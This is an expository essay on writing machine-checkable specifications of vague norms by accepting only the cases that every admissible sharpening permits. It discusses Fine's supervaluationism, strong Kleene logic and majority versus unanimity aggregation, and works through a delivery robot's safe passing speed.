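# Specifying only the clear cases of a vague norm

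## Vague norms and the proposal to specify only their clear part

A norm is vague when it has borderline cases, meaning acts to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Drive safely" and "treat applicants fairly" are vague norms. Some driving is plainly safe and some plainly is not, but competent, well-informed people hesitate or disagree about the cases in between. People can mostly follow such norms by using judgement, and a supervisor or a court decides the cases that judgement doesn't settle. A computer program that has to obey such a norm usually needs a stricter statement that sorts every act it might perform into permitted or not permitted. One proposal is to permit only conduct that is acceptable on every reasonable way of making the norm precise, which excludes the doubtful conduct.

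### What a formal specification demands

A formal specification describes what a system should do, in a language exact enough for a machine to check. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, distinguishes it from verification, which establishes that the code behaves as specified. Specifications range from single tests (for this input, return that output) to logical formulas that a proof tool checks against every possible input.

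In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) give an example from a plotting library. A user complained that a chart's axis did not stretch to fit the whole histogram. The matching specification requires a box around the data such that every point lies inside it and each of its four sides touches at least one point. For any list of points, any given box either meets this condition or fails it.

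German law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance". Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey attempts to put traffic law into logic and describe how one team handled this rule. The team worked with legal experts and drew on court interpretations and on a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h. Under this formula a gap of 49 metres at that speed is too short, but the word "sufficient" doesn't settle whether it is. The team therefore added a threshold that isn't in the wording of the law. The threshold may well be right, but a proof can only show that a car always keeps to it, not that it correctly captures what the law requires. Lahiri writes that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct, and Ma and colleagues hold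 that nothing can guarantee a match between a specification and an informal intention.

### Vagueness and its neighbours

In everyday speech, "vague" covers several defects that call for different repairs. The philosopher Kit Fine separated them using invented words for whole numbers. His example of vagueness in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) is the word "nice", whose entire meaning is that a number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. This leaves 13, 14 and 15 unsettled, and neither arithmetic nor research into usage will settle them, because the word has no further meaning to discover. Fine takes vagueness to be this kind of deficiency of meaning.

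A different definition of "nice" can produce a different defect. If "nice" has two separate meanings, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14", it is ambiguous, because 15 is nice in one meaning and not in the other. If "nice" just means "greater than 15", it is general. It covers infinitely many numbers, so calling a number nice gives little information about it, but it has no borderline cases. Some questions that use the word may still be unanswerable. Fine's example is whether there are infinitely many nice twin primes (pairs of primes two apart), which may be undecidable but is not vague.

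Ordinary ignorance is easy to mistake for vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She works out his body mass index and then consults a weight-for-height chart. Each step may remove some doubt. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could settle the matter. Similarly, a machine with a better sensor can establish that a pedestrian is 0.8 metres away and not 0.9, but the sensor cannot settle whether a certain speed is safe at 0.8 metres if the norm leaves that open.

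Ambiguity is easy to resolve by asking the speaker. "Child" can mean offspring of any age or a young person, and a speaker can say which they meant. But they cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because that would be a new use of the word. Someone writing a specification is in a similar position. Lahiri considers the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this might mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Accepting only outputs that satisfy both readings would not work here, because no output does once a list contains a repeat. But the client knows which reading they want, whereas a client who asks for a "safe" speed often has no exact limit in mind.

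Unlike Fine, Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, in which the competing meanings lie close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm") instead of far apart, like the two meanings of "bat". This difference matters little here, because on either account a vague norm has a family of precise versions, which is all the proposal needs. Each fully precise version is a sharpening, which philosophers also call a "precisification". Many norms have both widely different meanings and borderline cases. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, observe that "harmful" might refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. After someone has settled on emotional harm, there are still borderline cases of it, so it makes sense to ask about the meaning first and sharpen afterwards.

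Open texture is harder to deal with. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945 for the fact that a word's use never fixes its application in every possible situation. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his examples of a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation, and a cat that grows to a gigantic size. Neither "gold" nor "cat" need be vague in daily use, and it becomes unclear whether they apply only when something unforeseen turns up. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but that nothing could remedy open texture. Fine brings the two closer together by calling a word extensionally vague if it has borderline cases and intensionally vague if it could have them. "Bald" would therefore remain intensionally vague in a world where every man had either a full head of hair or none. The later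 article *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for much the same assimilation, because he saw open texture as the possibility of vagueness.

Waismann's distinction is useful for writing specifications, whatever its philosophical standing. A careful author can survey a norm's borderline cases and avoid them, but can't do the same for cases nobody has thought of, and an exact formula gives a result for those too. For example, a rule about a robot's speed and its distance from walkers still applies when a child on a scooter is rolling towards the robot, although neither quantity measures the scooter's speed.

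Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, goes further and argues that vague, evolving or contested norms permanently resist automation, whatever the size of the model. One of Li's examples is a researcher who has to judge whether a project meets a grant's requirement of "reasonable progress". The example is fair, but it supports a weaker claim than Li's. A project that has met every milestone early is making reasonable progress on any sensible reading. To automate that verdict, a system needs to recognize that the case is clear, but it doesn't need a theory of the hard cases.

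### Accepting only the clear cases

Under the proposal, a specification of Fine's vague predicate "nice" accepts only the clearly nice numbers, which are those greater than 15, and refuses the rest. This is, word for word, the definition of the general but exact "nice". The exact definition refuses 15 because it is not nice. The conservative specification of the vague word refuses 15 because it is an unsettled case and the author has chosen to exclude all such cases, so the refusal does not imply that 15 is not nice.

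Any exact rule that stands in for a vague norm can go wrong in two ways: it can accept a bad act or refuse a good one. In software research, Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid programs and complete if it does reject incorrect ones. Ma and colleagues use automated auditors to search for correct code that a specification rejects, which shows it is too strong, and faulty code that it accepts, which shows it is too weak. In Lahiri's terms, a conservative specification deliberately gives up some soundness for the sake of completeness, so it is meant to err by refusing good acts.

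That is attractive where a bad act injures someone and a refused act only delays things by a few seconds, but less so where refusals accumulate. Manas and colleagues imagine an automated car at a four-way stop that never edges forward, because creeping into the junction too early can be a violation, and so might wait there forever.

Whether a decision about a borderline act is an error depends on how the norm is sharpened. Accepting 15 as nice is a mistake on some sharpenings, and refusing it is a mistake on others. A conservative specification guarantees only that no act it accepts is bad on any admissible sharpening, meaning one that respects the norm's settled cases and the logical links between its cases. It may refuse acts that are good on some admissible sharpenings, or even on all of them. A rule that accepts only numbers above 1,000 is a conservative specification of "nice", and so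 is a rule that accepts nothing. Safety in this sense is very easy to achieve, but it is difficult to keep enough of the good acts for the system to be worth having.

The proposal comes in three forms. The first is truth in every sharpening, which philosophers call supertruth. The author describes the whole family of sharpenings, and the system may do only what all of them permit. The second is a whitelist, which names the permitted acts individually or by type and forbids everything else. The third is a margin, which keeps the system some distance from a boundary whose exact position is uncertain.

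Each of these competes with two other policies. One is to pick a single sharpening and apply it, as the team with the speedometer rule did. This preserves more of the useful conduct, but some of what it permits will be unacceptable on other, equally reasonable readings. The other policy is to work with degrees. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to represent social, legal and ethical rules for robots. Degrees describe the grey zone more accurately than a yes or a no, but the robot still has to pass the pedestrian or wait, so somebody has to set a boundary by deciding what degree of safety is enough. Égré makes the same point about machine classifiers, where the model outputs a probability and the cut-off that turns it into a decision depends partly on what is at stake.

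### A delivery robot on the pavement

The example from here on is a delivery robot that travels along pavements under the norm "pass pedestrians at a safe speed". Let v be its speed in metres per second and d its clearance, the gap in metres between it and the pedestrian it is passing. Assume for now that the robot measures both exactly, so any remaining doubt comes from the word "safe".

One family of sharpenings ties the permitted speed to the clearance:

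v ≤ k·d, with k anywhere from 1 to 2.

Each value of k is one sharpening. If the robot swerved straight at the pedestrian without changing speed, it would need at least 1/k seconds to cover the gap, or one second for k = 1 and half a second for k = 2. At a clearance of half a metre, the robot may travel at up to 0.5 m/s under the strictest sharpening (k = 1) and up to 1 m/s under the most lenient (k = 2).

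Another family ignores clearance and sets a flat limit:

v ≤ c, with c anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5.

This range runs roughly from a stroll to an ordinary walking pace. The idea might be that pedestrians are comfortable with things that move about as fast as they do, and that distance matters less.

People who accept the flat limit can still disagree about the number, while others disagree about which features of the situation bear on safety. Égré calls the second kind of disagreement multidimensional vagueness. It is common in the norms that matter most, such as "fair" and "qualified", which leave open both the relevant considerations and their weights. A specification that allows for disagreement only about the number would leave out this second kind.

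### Theories of vagueness in AI, and why the question is pressing now

People have connected AI specifications with the philosophy of vagueness before. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) sorted the AI safety and ethics debates of the time by the theory of vagueness each side seemed to assume. Epistemicists hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary, but that we do not know where it lies. Dobbe and colleagues found this attitude in work on learning human preferences from behaviour, which treats the right objective as a fact to be discovered. Ontic incomparabilists hold that the world offers no objective basis for choosing one boundary over another, a view the paper linked to value pluralism and to campaigners who reject some systems outright. Semantic indeterminists hold that a concept is only as definite as its community's agreement about it,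 which the paper linked to the many competing statistical definitions of fairness. Dobbe and colleagues thought each response was partial, and argued that formal work could not replace deliberation among the people a system affects.

These pairings are loose, and most are debatable, but the choice of theory changes the purpose of a conservative specification. To an epistemicist, the sharpenings of "safe speed" are rival guesses at one hidden limit, and caution is a hedge that better evidence should gradually make unnecessary. On the other two views there is no hidden limit, so more data alone will not expand the robot's range of permitted speeds. That range will grow only if people agree to draw the line more precisely.

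Until recently, this was an academic matter for most software, because proving that a program met any specification was rarely practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years. As proofs become easier to produce, the choice of what to prove matters more. On 500 real software issues, Ma and colleagues found that giving an AI agent a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85% to 95%. Agents that had to write their own specification did no better than agents without one, and only 56% of those specifications survived an audit. The usual fault was that they constrained only part of the required behaviour. Bug reports are mostly incomplete or ambiguous, not vague in Fine's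 sense, so these figures measure the general difficulty of writing down what people want. Vague norms present a further difficulty. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line into executable logic, and their best method got 75% of them right. They used GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models, so the score would probably be higher today, but a better translator would not make the courts' wording any more definite.

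Deployed systems already settle what vague terms mean, usually without any specification. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe language models used to decide what counts as "hate speech" on a platform or who counts as "qualified" for a job. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue under a law against books that depict "sex acts". The model tends to produce one reading and present it as the answer, and the people affected never learn that there were others. *DATUM* (2026), a system for spatial reasoning with language models, instead returns the verdict "Contingent" when the reasonable interpretations of a question disagree, and lists each interpretation with its answer. That works when a person can read the list, but the delivery robot has to choose a single speed despite the disagreement. Requiring every sharpening to agree is only one rule for making that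 choice. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) treats it as one of several methods for aggregating the verdicts of competing interpretations, much as a committee might require unanimity or accept less.

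## Truth under every admissible sharpening

The demand that every sharpening agree comes from supervaluationism, the theory of vagueness that Fine set out in 1975. On this theory, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, describes this as a procedure in which one works out the answer for each admissible sharpening and, if the answer is always the same, concludes that the lack of precision did no harm.

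### Why a third truth value is not enough

A simpler treatment would give borderline sentences a third truth value, "indefinite", and extend the truth tables of ordinary logic to cover it. Fine first considered this approach and required the new tables to meet two conditions. They should give the ordinary result whenever every part of a sentence is true or false (fidelity), and a sentence that is already true or false should keep its value when a borderline case is later settled (stability). The tables that meet both conditions and leave as little as possible indefinite are called the strong Kleene tables, after the logician Stephen Kleene. In these tables, "A and B" is true if both parts are true, false if at least one is false, and otherwise indefinite. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise indefinite.

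Fine's counterexample is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, so the tables make "the blob is pink and red" indefinite as well. But that sentence is false, because pink and red exclude each other and the blob is only one of them wherever the line between them goes. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indefinite, because it repeats an indefinite sentence. Both sentences join two indefinite parts with "and", so a table that uses only the values of the parts must give them the same value and get at least one of them wrong.

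Adding truth values between true and false doesn't solve this problem. In fuzzy logic, a conjunction usually takes the value of its less true part, so if "Donald is bald" is half true, the contradiction "Donald is bald and Donald is not bald" is also half true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The strong Kleene tables lose what Fine called penumbral connections, the logical links that hold among borderline cases. For the delivery robot at a clearance of half a metre, both 0.7 m/s and 0.8 m/s are borderline safe speeds. "0.8 is safe but 0.7 is not" is false under every sharpening in both families, because each sharpening sets an upper speed limit. The tables make the sentence indefinite, so a verification tool that relied on them could not use the fact that slowing down never makes a safe pass unsafe. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) reports a similar loss in theories of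 truth, where strong Kleene logic fails to count "the Liar sentence is true or it is not" as a truth. Saul Kripke suggested supervaluations as a remedy there too.

### From partial to complete specifications

Fine instead considers how a language could become more precise. He calls each stage of that process a specification. A specification labels every simple sentence true, false or indefinite. It is complete if it leaves nothing indefinite, and partial otherwise. One specification extends another if it keeps all of the other's true and false labels, and it may add more.

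For example, "0.8 m/s is safe at half a metre" starts out indefinite. Suppose the robot's operator decides that only clearance matters, so the rule is v ≤ k·d, with k still anywhere from 1 to 2. The sentence remains indefinite because it is true only if k is at least 1.6. If the operator then decides that k must be at least 1.7, the sentence becomes true and stays true whatever value of k the operator finally picks.

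Fine keeps fidelity and stability in this new setting and adds two further conditions. Completability requires that every partial specification can be extended to a complete one. Resolution requires that an indefinite sentence be true in some extension and false in another. He argues that only one definition of truth satisfies all four conditions: a sentence is true at a given stage if it is true in every complete specification that extends that stage. Truth without qualification is then supertruth, or truth in all the admissible complete specifications; as Fine puts it, "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

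The definition restores the penumbral connections. Every complete specification makes the blob either pink or red, but not both, so "pink and red" is false. If the blob is also borderline small, some complete specifications make it pink and small while others don't, so "pink and small" is rightly indefinite.

Completability is the condition that people question most. Nobody could make a whole language perfectly precise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many complete sharpenings would be too complicated to remember. Varzi observes that a supervaluationist can instead sharpen only the words in the sentence under discussion. That is enough for specifying a norm, since a rule about "safe speed" doesn't require precise versions of "pedestrian" or "bald" unless it uses those words. Deciding which sharpenings are admissible is harder, and everything that follows takes the robot's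 two families as given.

### The robot's clearly permitted region

Under the first family the robot's speed must satisfy v ≤ k·d for every k from 1 to 2. If it satisfies v ≤ d, it satisfies all the others, since k·d is never smaller than d. The clearly permitted region for this family alone is therefore v ≤ d, its strictest member. The same reasoning applied to the flat limits gives v ≤ 1.0. Whenever the sharpenings are nested, meaning that of any two, one permits everything the other does, being cautious is the same as adopting the strictest one, if there is one. (If k could take any value above 1 but not 1 itself, there would be no strictest member, but the region would still be v ≤ d.)

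When both families are admissible, the robot has to respect both limits:

v ≤ min(d, 1.0).

An act is clearly forbidden if every sharpening forbids it, which happens when v is greater than both 2d and 1.5. An act is borderline if some sharpenings forbid it and others permit it.

| Clearance (m) | Limits tied to clearance (m/s) | Flat limits (m/s) | Clearly permitted (m/s) | Clearly forbidden (m/s) |
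|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.0 to 1.5 | up to 0.3 | above 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.5 | up to 0.5 | above 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 1.5 | up to 1.0 | above 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 1.0 to 1.5 | up to 1.0 | above 4.0 |

The region that every admissible sharpening permits is smaller than the region any single one permits. The strictest clearance rule would let the robot move at 2 m/s with two metres of clearance, and the strictest flat limit would let it move at 1 m/s with ten centimetres. The combined rule allows neither. It need not match anyone's idea of "safe speed", because it keeps only the overlap between the views of people who disagree about what matters. Adding another family of sharpenings either shrinks the region or leaves it unchanged.

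Standpoint logic, which Gómez Álvarez and Rudolph introduced in 2021, records where a disagreement comes from, which supertruth does not. In *Non-Monotonic S4F Standpoint Logic (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2025), each named standpoint has its own set of precisifications, and a universal standpoint has all of them. A sentence is "unequivocal" to a standpoint if it is true in every one of that standpoint's precisifications. If we treat the robot's two families as standpoints, it is unequivocal to the clearance standpoint that 1.8 m/s is safe at two metres, and unequivocal to the flat-limit standpoint that it is not. At half a metre, 0.8 m/s is unequivocally safe on the flat-limit standpoint, but it is borderline because the clearance standpoint is itself divided. More precise wording within the clearance family could settle that case, but no choice of k or c will settle the one at two metres.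 *Standpoint Logics with Defeasible Beliefs* (2026) extends the language to rules with exceptions, so that it can be unequivocal to a standpoint that one thing *usually* implies another.

### Why every sharpening and not most of them

Majority rule would allow the robot higher speeds. If only the clearance family is used and every value of k counts equally, a speed below 1.5·d is safe under most sharpenings. At half a metre, that limit is 0.75 m/s.

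But that figure depends on how one counts the sharpenings. They can also be labelled by 1/k, the time the robot would need to cover the gap. If every time between half a second and one second counts equally, the middle value is 0.75 seconds, which gives k = 1.33 and a limit of 0.67 m/s. Nothing in the norm favours one way of counting over the other, and requiring all the sharpenings to agree gives 0.5 m/s either way.

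Majority rule can also contradict itself. List and colleagues show this with three perspectives and two sentences, and three of the robot's sharpenings reproduce their pattern:

| Sharpening | 0.8 m/s is safe at 0.5 m | 1.6 m/s is safe at 2 m | Both are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| v ≤ 2d | true | true | true |
| v ≤ 1.0 | true | false | false |
| v ≤ d | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
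| Unanimity | neither | neither | neither |

By majority, the first pass is safe and the second pass is safe, but it is false that both are safe. These three verdicts contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof tool that started from them could "prove" that any speed is safe.

List and colleagues go on to prove that supervaluationism is the only way of combining perspectives that meets five conditions:

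- Unrestricted domain: the method gives a result for every combination of classical verdicts that the perspectives might contain.
- Consequence-closed truth: whatever follows logically from overall truths is also an overall truth.
- Global unanimity preservation: if the perspectives agree on every sentence, the overall verdicts are the ones they share.
- Sentence-wise independence: whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which perspectives make that very sentence true.
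- Sensitivity: for every perspective there is some situation in which changing it would change the overall result.

The proof starts from independence, which says that whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which perspectives make it true. A method can therefore be described by listing the groups of perspectives that are enough to make a sentence true overall, which List and colleagues call winning coalitions. Logical closure requires that the same coalitions win for every sentence and that the overlap of any two winning coalitions also wins. Suppose that perspectives 1 and 2 make A true overall, and perspectives 1 and 3 make B true overall. Then "A and B" must be true overall, although only perspective 1 makes it true, so perspective 1 must be a winning coalition by itself. Majority rule fails at this step because any two of three perspectives are enough but one is not.

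With finitely many perspectives, repeatedly taking the overlap of winning coalitions gives a single smallest one. It can't be empty, because then even a contradiction would count as true. A sentence is true overall exactly when every perspective in this coalition makes it true, so perspectives outside it never matter. Sensitivity rules out perspectives that never matter, so the coalition must include every perspective. The theorem also holds for infinitely many perspectives, though the argument is subtler. The robot example requires this case because k can be any number from 1 to 2.

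Any other method has to give up one of the conditions, and List and colleagues examine what happens when each is dropped. Dropping sensitivity still leaves a unanimity method, but only among a favoured subset of perspectives, which amounts to counting fewer sharpenings as admissible. For the robot, this might mean ignoring the flat limits. Dropping global unanimity preservation doesn't help, since it mainly allows methods whose verdicts are fixed in advance.

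If we give up independence, we can vote on basic sentences only and derive the rest by logic. In the table above, each pass would be voted safe, and "both are safe" would follow. The result is consistent, but it counts both passes as safe when they are both safe on only one of the three sharpenings, and it depends on which sentences we choose to treat as basic.

If the closure condition is weakened to require only consistency, a supermajority of sharpenings can be enough. Let m be the size of the largest set of sentences that is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. A threshold above (m − 1)/m then guarantees consistency. For two passes and the claim that they are not both safe, m is 3, so more than two thirds of the sharpenings must agree. For a route with twenty passes, m is 21, and the threshold rises to just over 95%. Even then, each of the twenty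 passes could count as safe overall while "all twenty are safe" does not count as true. Only a threshold of 100% guarantees the inference from the individual claims to the claim about all twenty.

Unrestricted domain is the easiest condition to give up when the sharpenings can be ordered from strict to lenient. Majority rule then gives the same verdicts as the middle sharpening, so its verdicts are consistent. List and colleagues think such an ordering may fit a single vague word such as "bald", but see no reason to expect one where disagreement has several sources. The clearance family can be ordered this way on its own, but not when combined with the other family.

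So the majority's limit of 1.5·d is logically acceptable for a single nested family. It is objectionable because at half a metre it permits 0.75 m/s, which is unsafe under every sharpening with k below 1.5. The theorem also doesn't show that caution is wise. If the closure condition required untruths, instead of truths, to be closed under logic, the only remaining method would count a sentence as true when at least one perspective makes it true. Applied to "this speed is safe", that method would permit the most lenient conduct anyone could defend. The case for unanimity therefore also needs the premise that doing something unsafe is worse than refusing something safe.

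### True either-or claims with no true instance

Let DA mean "it is definitely the case that A", which holds when A is true under every admissible sharpening. If A and B are each definitely true, then so is "A and B". But "A or B" can be definitely true when neither A nor B is. The blob, for example, is definitely pink or red, but it is not definitely pink and not definitely red. Fine explains that different halves of the sentence are true under different sharpenings, and he compares this to ambiguity. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a place for money. If John was out fishing, the first half is true only on the riverside meaning, and the second half only on the money meaning.

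The same thing happens with "there is". At half a metre, "there is a fastest safe speed" is supertrue, because every sharpening sets a limit. The limit is 0.5 m/s under v ≤ d, 1.0 m/s under v ≤ 2d and 1.5 m/s under the most lenient flat limit, so no speed is the fastest safe one under all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains why supervaluationists need this result. According to the paradox, if one grain is not a heap, and adding a grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, then no number of grains is a heap. Supervaluationists reject the second premise, so they must say that some grain makes the difference, but they add that this is true of no particular grain. Critics find it odd that a claim that something exists could be true when no instance of it is.

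This matters for a machine that has to act, whether or not it is a good theory of language. Suppose the operator orders the robot to pass pedestrians at the fastest safe speed. Exactly one speed complies under each sharpening, but it is not the same speed under all of them. "Some speed is permitted" is therefore supertrue, yet no speed is clearly permitted, and the robot needs a fallback action. The original norm doesn't have this problem because it only sets an upper limit, and 0.4 m/s complies under every sharpening. An engineer could easily miss the difference. If they check each sharpening separately to confirm that the robot always has a permitted move, every check succeeds, even for the operator's order. They need to establish that the same move is permitted under all the sharpenings.

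The word "definitely" also disrupts some usual rules of proof. Fine holds that DA follows from A, because asserting A already means asserting it under every sharpening. In ordinary logic, contraposition (the rule that turns inferences around) would then let us conclude that if A is not definitely true, it is false. The robot could infer "0.8 m/s is unsafe" from "0.8 m/s is not clearly safe", which doesn't follow. A supervaluationist who defines validity in this way therefore has to restrict both contraposition and proof by contradiction. Varzi prefers to call an argument valid if it preserves truth within each sharpening. On that definition, DA does not follow from A, since v ≤ 2d makes 0.8 m/s safe but not definitely safe, and the usual rules still hold. Varzi's definition is better for anyone using standard proof software, which relies on those rules.

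### What other theories would make of a conservative specification

Not everyone accepts supervaluationism. The main alternatives can all accommodate the robot's rule v ≤ min(d, 1.0), but they differ on what it achieves.

If the epistemicists are right and the hidden boundary of "safe" at half a metre is 0.65 m/s, then 0.6 m/s is safe, and a robot that refuses it makes an excusable mistake. But epistemicism also makes the guarantee stronger. If the true limit is among the sharpenings, the robot never moves at an unsafe speed, whereas a supervaluationist can promise only that its speeds are safe on every admissible sharpening. If the true limit is stricter than all the sharpenings, the guarantee fails.

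Timothy Williamson, epistemicism's best-known defender, gives a reason for keeping away from the boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that inexact knowledge needs a margin for error, so one can know that a case is safe only if cases that differ very slightly from it are safe too. Some safe cases near the boundary therefore can't be known to be safe, and a conservative specification can be understood as permitting only what its author can know is safe. But epistemicism doesn't require a case to be safe under every candidate limit. An epistemicist can also give each candidate a probability and accept a one per cent risk when the delivery is urgent. Many philosophers find hidden boundaries hard to believe in, and even epistemicists concede that the idea is counterintuitive.

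Subvaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true under at least one sharpening, so a borderline speed is both safe and unsafe. A programmer who wrote "permit whatever is safe" with this notion of truth would let the robot do 1.5 m/s at half a metre. To exclude borderline cases, the rule has to be "permit whatever is safe and not also unsafe", which permits exactly the supervaluationist's region. Fine remarked that the dispute between the two views might be purely verbal for this reason. Anyone using a formal rule should check which notion of truth it uses, because the same English sentence can set the strictest limit or the most lenient.

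Strong Kleene logic gives the same verdicts as supervaluationism on simple sentences such as "0.4 m/s is safe at half a metre", so it leaves the robot's region unchanged. The two differ on compounds, but every sentence that strong Kleene logic makes true is also true under supervaluationism, so a specification based on it is still conservative. It loses penumbral connections, as in the blob example. However, it makes "passing on the left is safe or passing on the right is safe" true only if one of the two is clearly safe. Fine regarded the corresponding principle for D as unacceptable, and he was right about the logic of colour words, but a robot about to move needs a specific side to take. A sensible design could use supertruth to reason about the norm and still require one clearly permitted option before acting. Strong Kleene verdicts also take less computation, because they need only the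 values of a sentence's parts and no search through the sharpenings of the whole.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine had changed his mind by 2020 and held that indeterminacy belongs to a range of cases and never to a single case. Someone who goes through the robot's speeds in order, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, has to suspend judgement somewhere, but there is no particular speed at which they have to. Williamson objects that Fine's logic for this view gives up too many unobjectionable inferences. If Fine's later view is right, no speed is borderline in itself, so 0.5 m/s does not mark the start of a borderline zone that existed before the rule. The rule's author chose to stop there and has to defend that choice.

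## Which sharpenings count as admissible

The robot's rule, v ≤ min(d, 1.0), depends on the two families of sharpenings assumed so far. Suppose the residents of a care home on the robot's route object to it. Many of them use walking frames and startle easily, and they consider nothing above 0.3 m/s safe, whatever the clearance. If their limit joins the set, the rule becomes:

v ≤ min(d, 0.3).

With a metre or more of clearance, the robot's top speed falls from 1.0 m/s to 0.3 m/s, so ten metres of pavement take 33 seconds instead of 10. The clearly forbidden speeds stay the same, because they depend on the most lenient sharpenings. Speeds above 0.3 m/s, up to and including 1.0 m/s, are now borderline.

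Leaving out an admissible sharpening is more dangerous than adding an unnecessary one. If the residents' limit is a reasonable reading of "safe" and the author omits it, the robot will pass people at speeds that an admissible sharpening forbids, yet it will still provably meet its specification. People are likely to notice an unnecessary limit, because the robot is slow and customers complain, but a missing limit may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt. If a specification had no sharpenings, nothing would be forbidden, so every act would pass verification. Fine avoids this by requiring at least one admissible sharpening.

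Many disputes about admissibility make no difference to the robot. For example, nobody has to decide whether k = 1.37 counts, because k = 1 is stricter. The author only has to check whether some admissible sharpening forbids an act that the current region permits.

### What the theory leaves open

Fine says little about which specifications are admissible. Informally, he counts a specification as admissible if it fits some way of making the language more precise, but his official theory treats admissibility as primitive, meaning that it uses the notion without defining it. His one constraint is that an admissible specification must preserve the original penumbral truths, such as the truth that if sociology is a science then so is psychology.

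These truths exclude a sharpening that permits 0.8 m/s but not 0.7 m/s at the same clearance. They don't exclude v ≤ 0.001 or v ≤ 20, since each permits every speed below its limit. Those sharpenings are inadmissible because they conflict with settled cases. The first forbids passing someone at 0.1 m/s with two metres to spare, which is safe, and the second permits passing at 20 m/s, which is not. Whether the residents' limit is admissible therefore depends on whether 0.4 m/s at two metres is a settled case of safe passing, as the operator thinks and the residents deny. Appealing to supertruth can't settle this, because an act is clearly safe only if every admissible sharpening permits it, and a sharpening is admissible only if it permits the clearly safe acts. Someone has to specify either the clearly safe acts or the admissible sharpenings without relying on the theory.

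Varzi divides the problem into two questions. The first is what a sharpening is, for example a separate precise language that resembles ours or a precise interpretation of the language we already have. The second is which sharpenings are admissible. Varzi considers the second question difficult in practice, citing Michael Dummett's remark that the "hard work" begins here, and also in principle, because "admissible" may itself be vague.

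The philosopher Neil McKinnon doubts that anyone can give a plausible theory of admissibility. Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, presents McKinnon's challenge as a dilemma. If every sharpening must rest on a principle, there are too few to account for the vagueness we find. If arbitrary sharpenings count too, there are too many, and some will separate things that differ in no way that matters. Weatherson answers with David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for a word's meaning. A word is vague when no candidate is the most natural. For "tall woman", neither "woman taller than 1,680 mm" nor "woman taller than 1,681 mm" is more natural than the other. An admissible sharpening breaks all such ties without reversing any existing ranking.

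Preferring more natural candidates would help exclude a rule that lets the robot go faster on Tuesdays, because the same rule without the exception is more natural. But it gives no obvious reason to prefer a limit of 1.0 m/s to one of 0.3 m/s.

### Whether sharpening a word changes its meaning

Some philosophers object to sharpening because a precise word seems to mean something different from the vague word it replaces. Varzi credits the objection to David Sanford, who published it in 1976. Fodor and Lepore develop it in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated* with the example of Al, a borderline case who has hair on one ninth of his head. They assume that there is no fact about whether Al is bald. They argue that no discovery about the world or about English could change this, so it is a conceptual truth that someone with that much hair is neither definitely bald nor definitely not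 bald. Every complete sharpening violates this truth by making "Al is bald" true or false, so they conclude that the sharpened word is no longer our word "bald".

Supervaluationists can't just dismiss conceptual truths, because they use them to exclude sharpenings on which something is both pink and red. Fine distinguishes sharpening from a mere change of meaning by whether sentences that were already true or false keep their values. Fodor and Lepore think this is the wrong test. If a calendar reform skipped a day, so that the third of next month was a Tuesday instead of a Monday, "Tuesday" would apply to different days but would seem to mean what it always did. A reform that created a six-day week, with Wednesday straight after Monday, would change what the words mean.

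Varzi reports Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin's reply that a single sharpening need not reflect every aspect of a word's meaning, since some features of a vague language may be global. For example, v ≤ d forbids 0.8 m/s at half a metre and v ≤ 2d permits it. Neither limit alone makes 0.8 m/s a borderline speed at that distance, but the two together do. The reply is good because it explains why the two conceptual truths deserve different treatment. "Red things are not pink" concerns what the words apply to, which every sharpening has to settle, whereas "Al is a borderline case" concerns how the sharpenings compare with one another. Fine would add that the ways a word can become more precise are already part of its meaning. Weatherson is even willing to accept that some sharpenings alter meanings, provided there is another criterion for choosing them.

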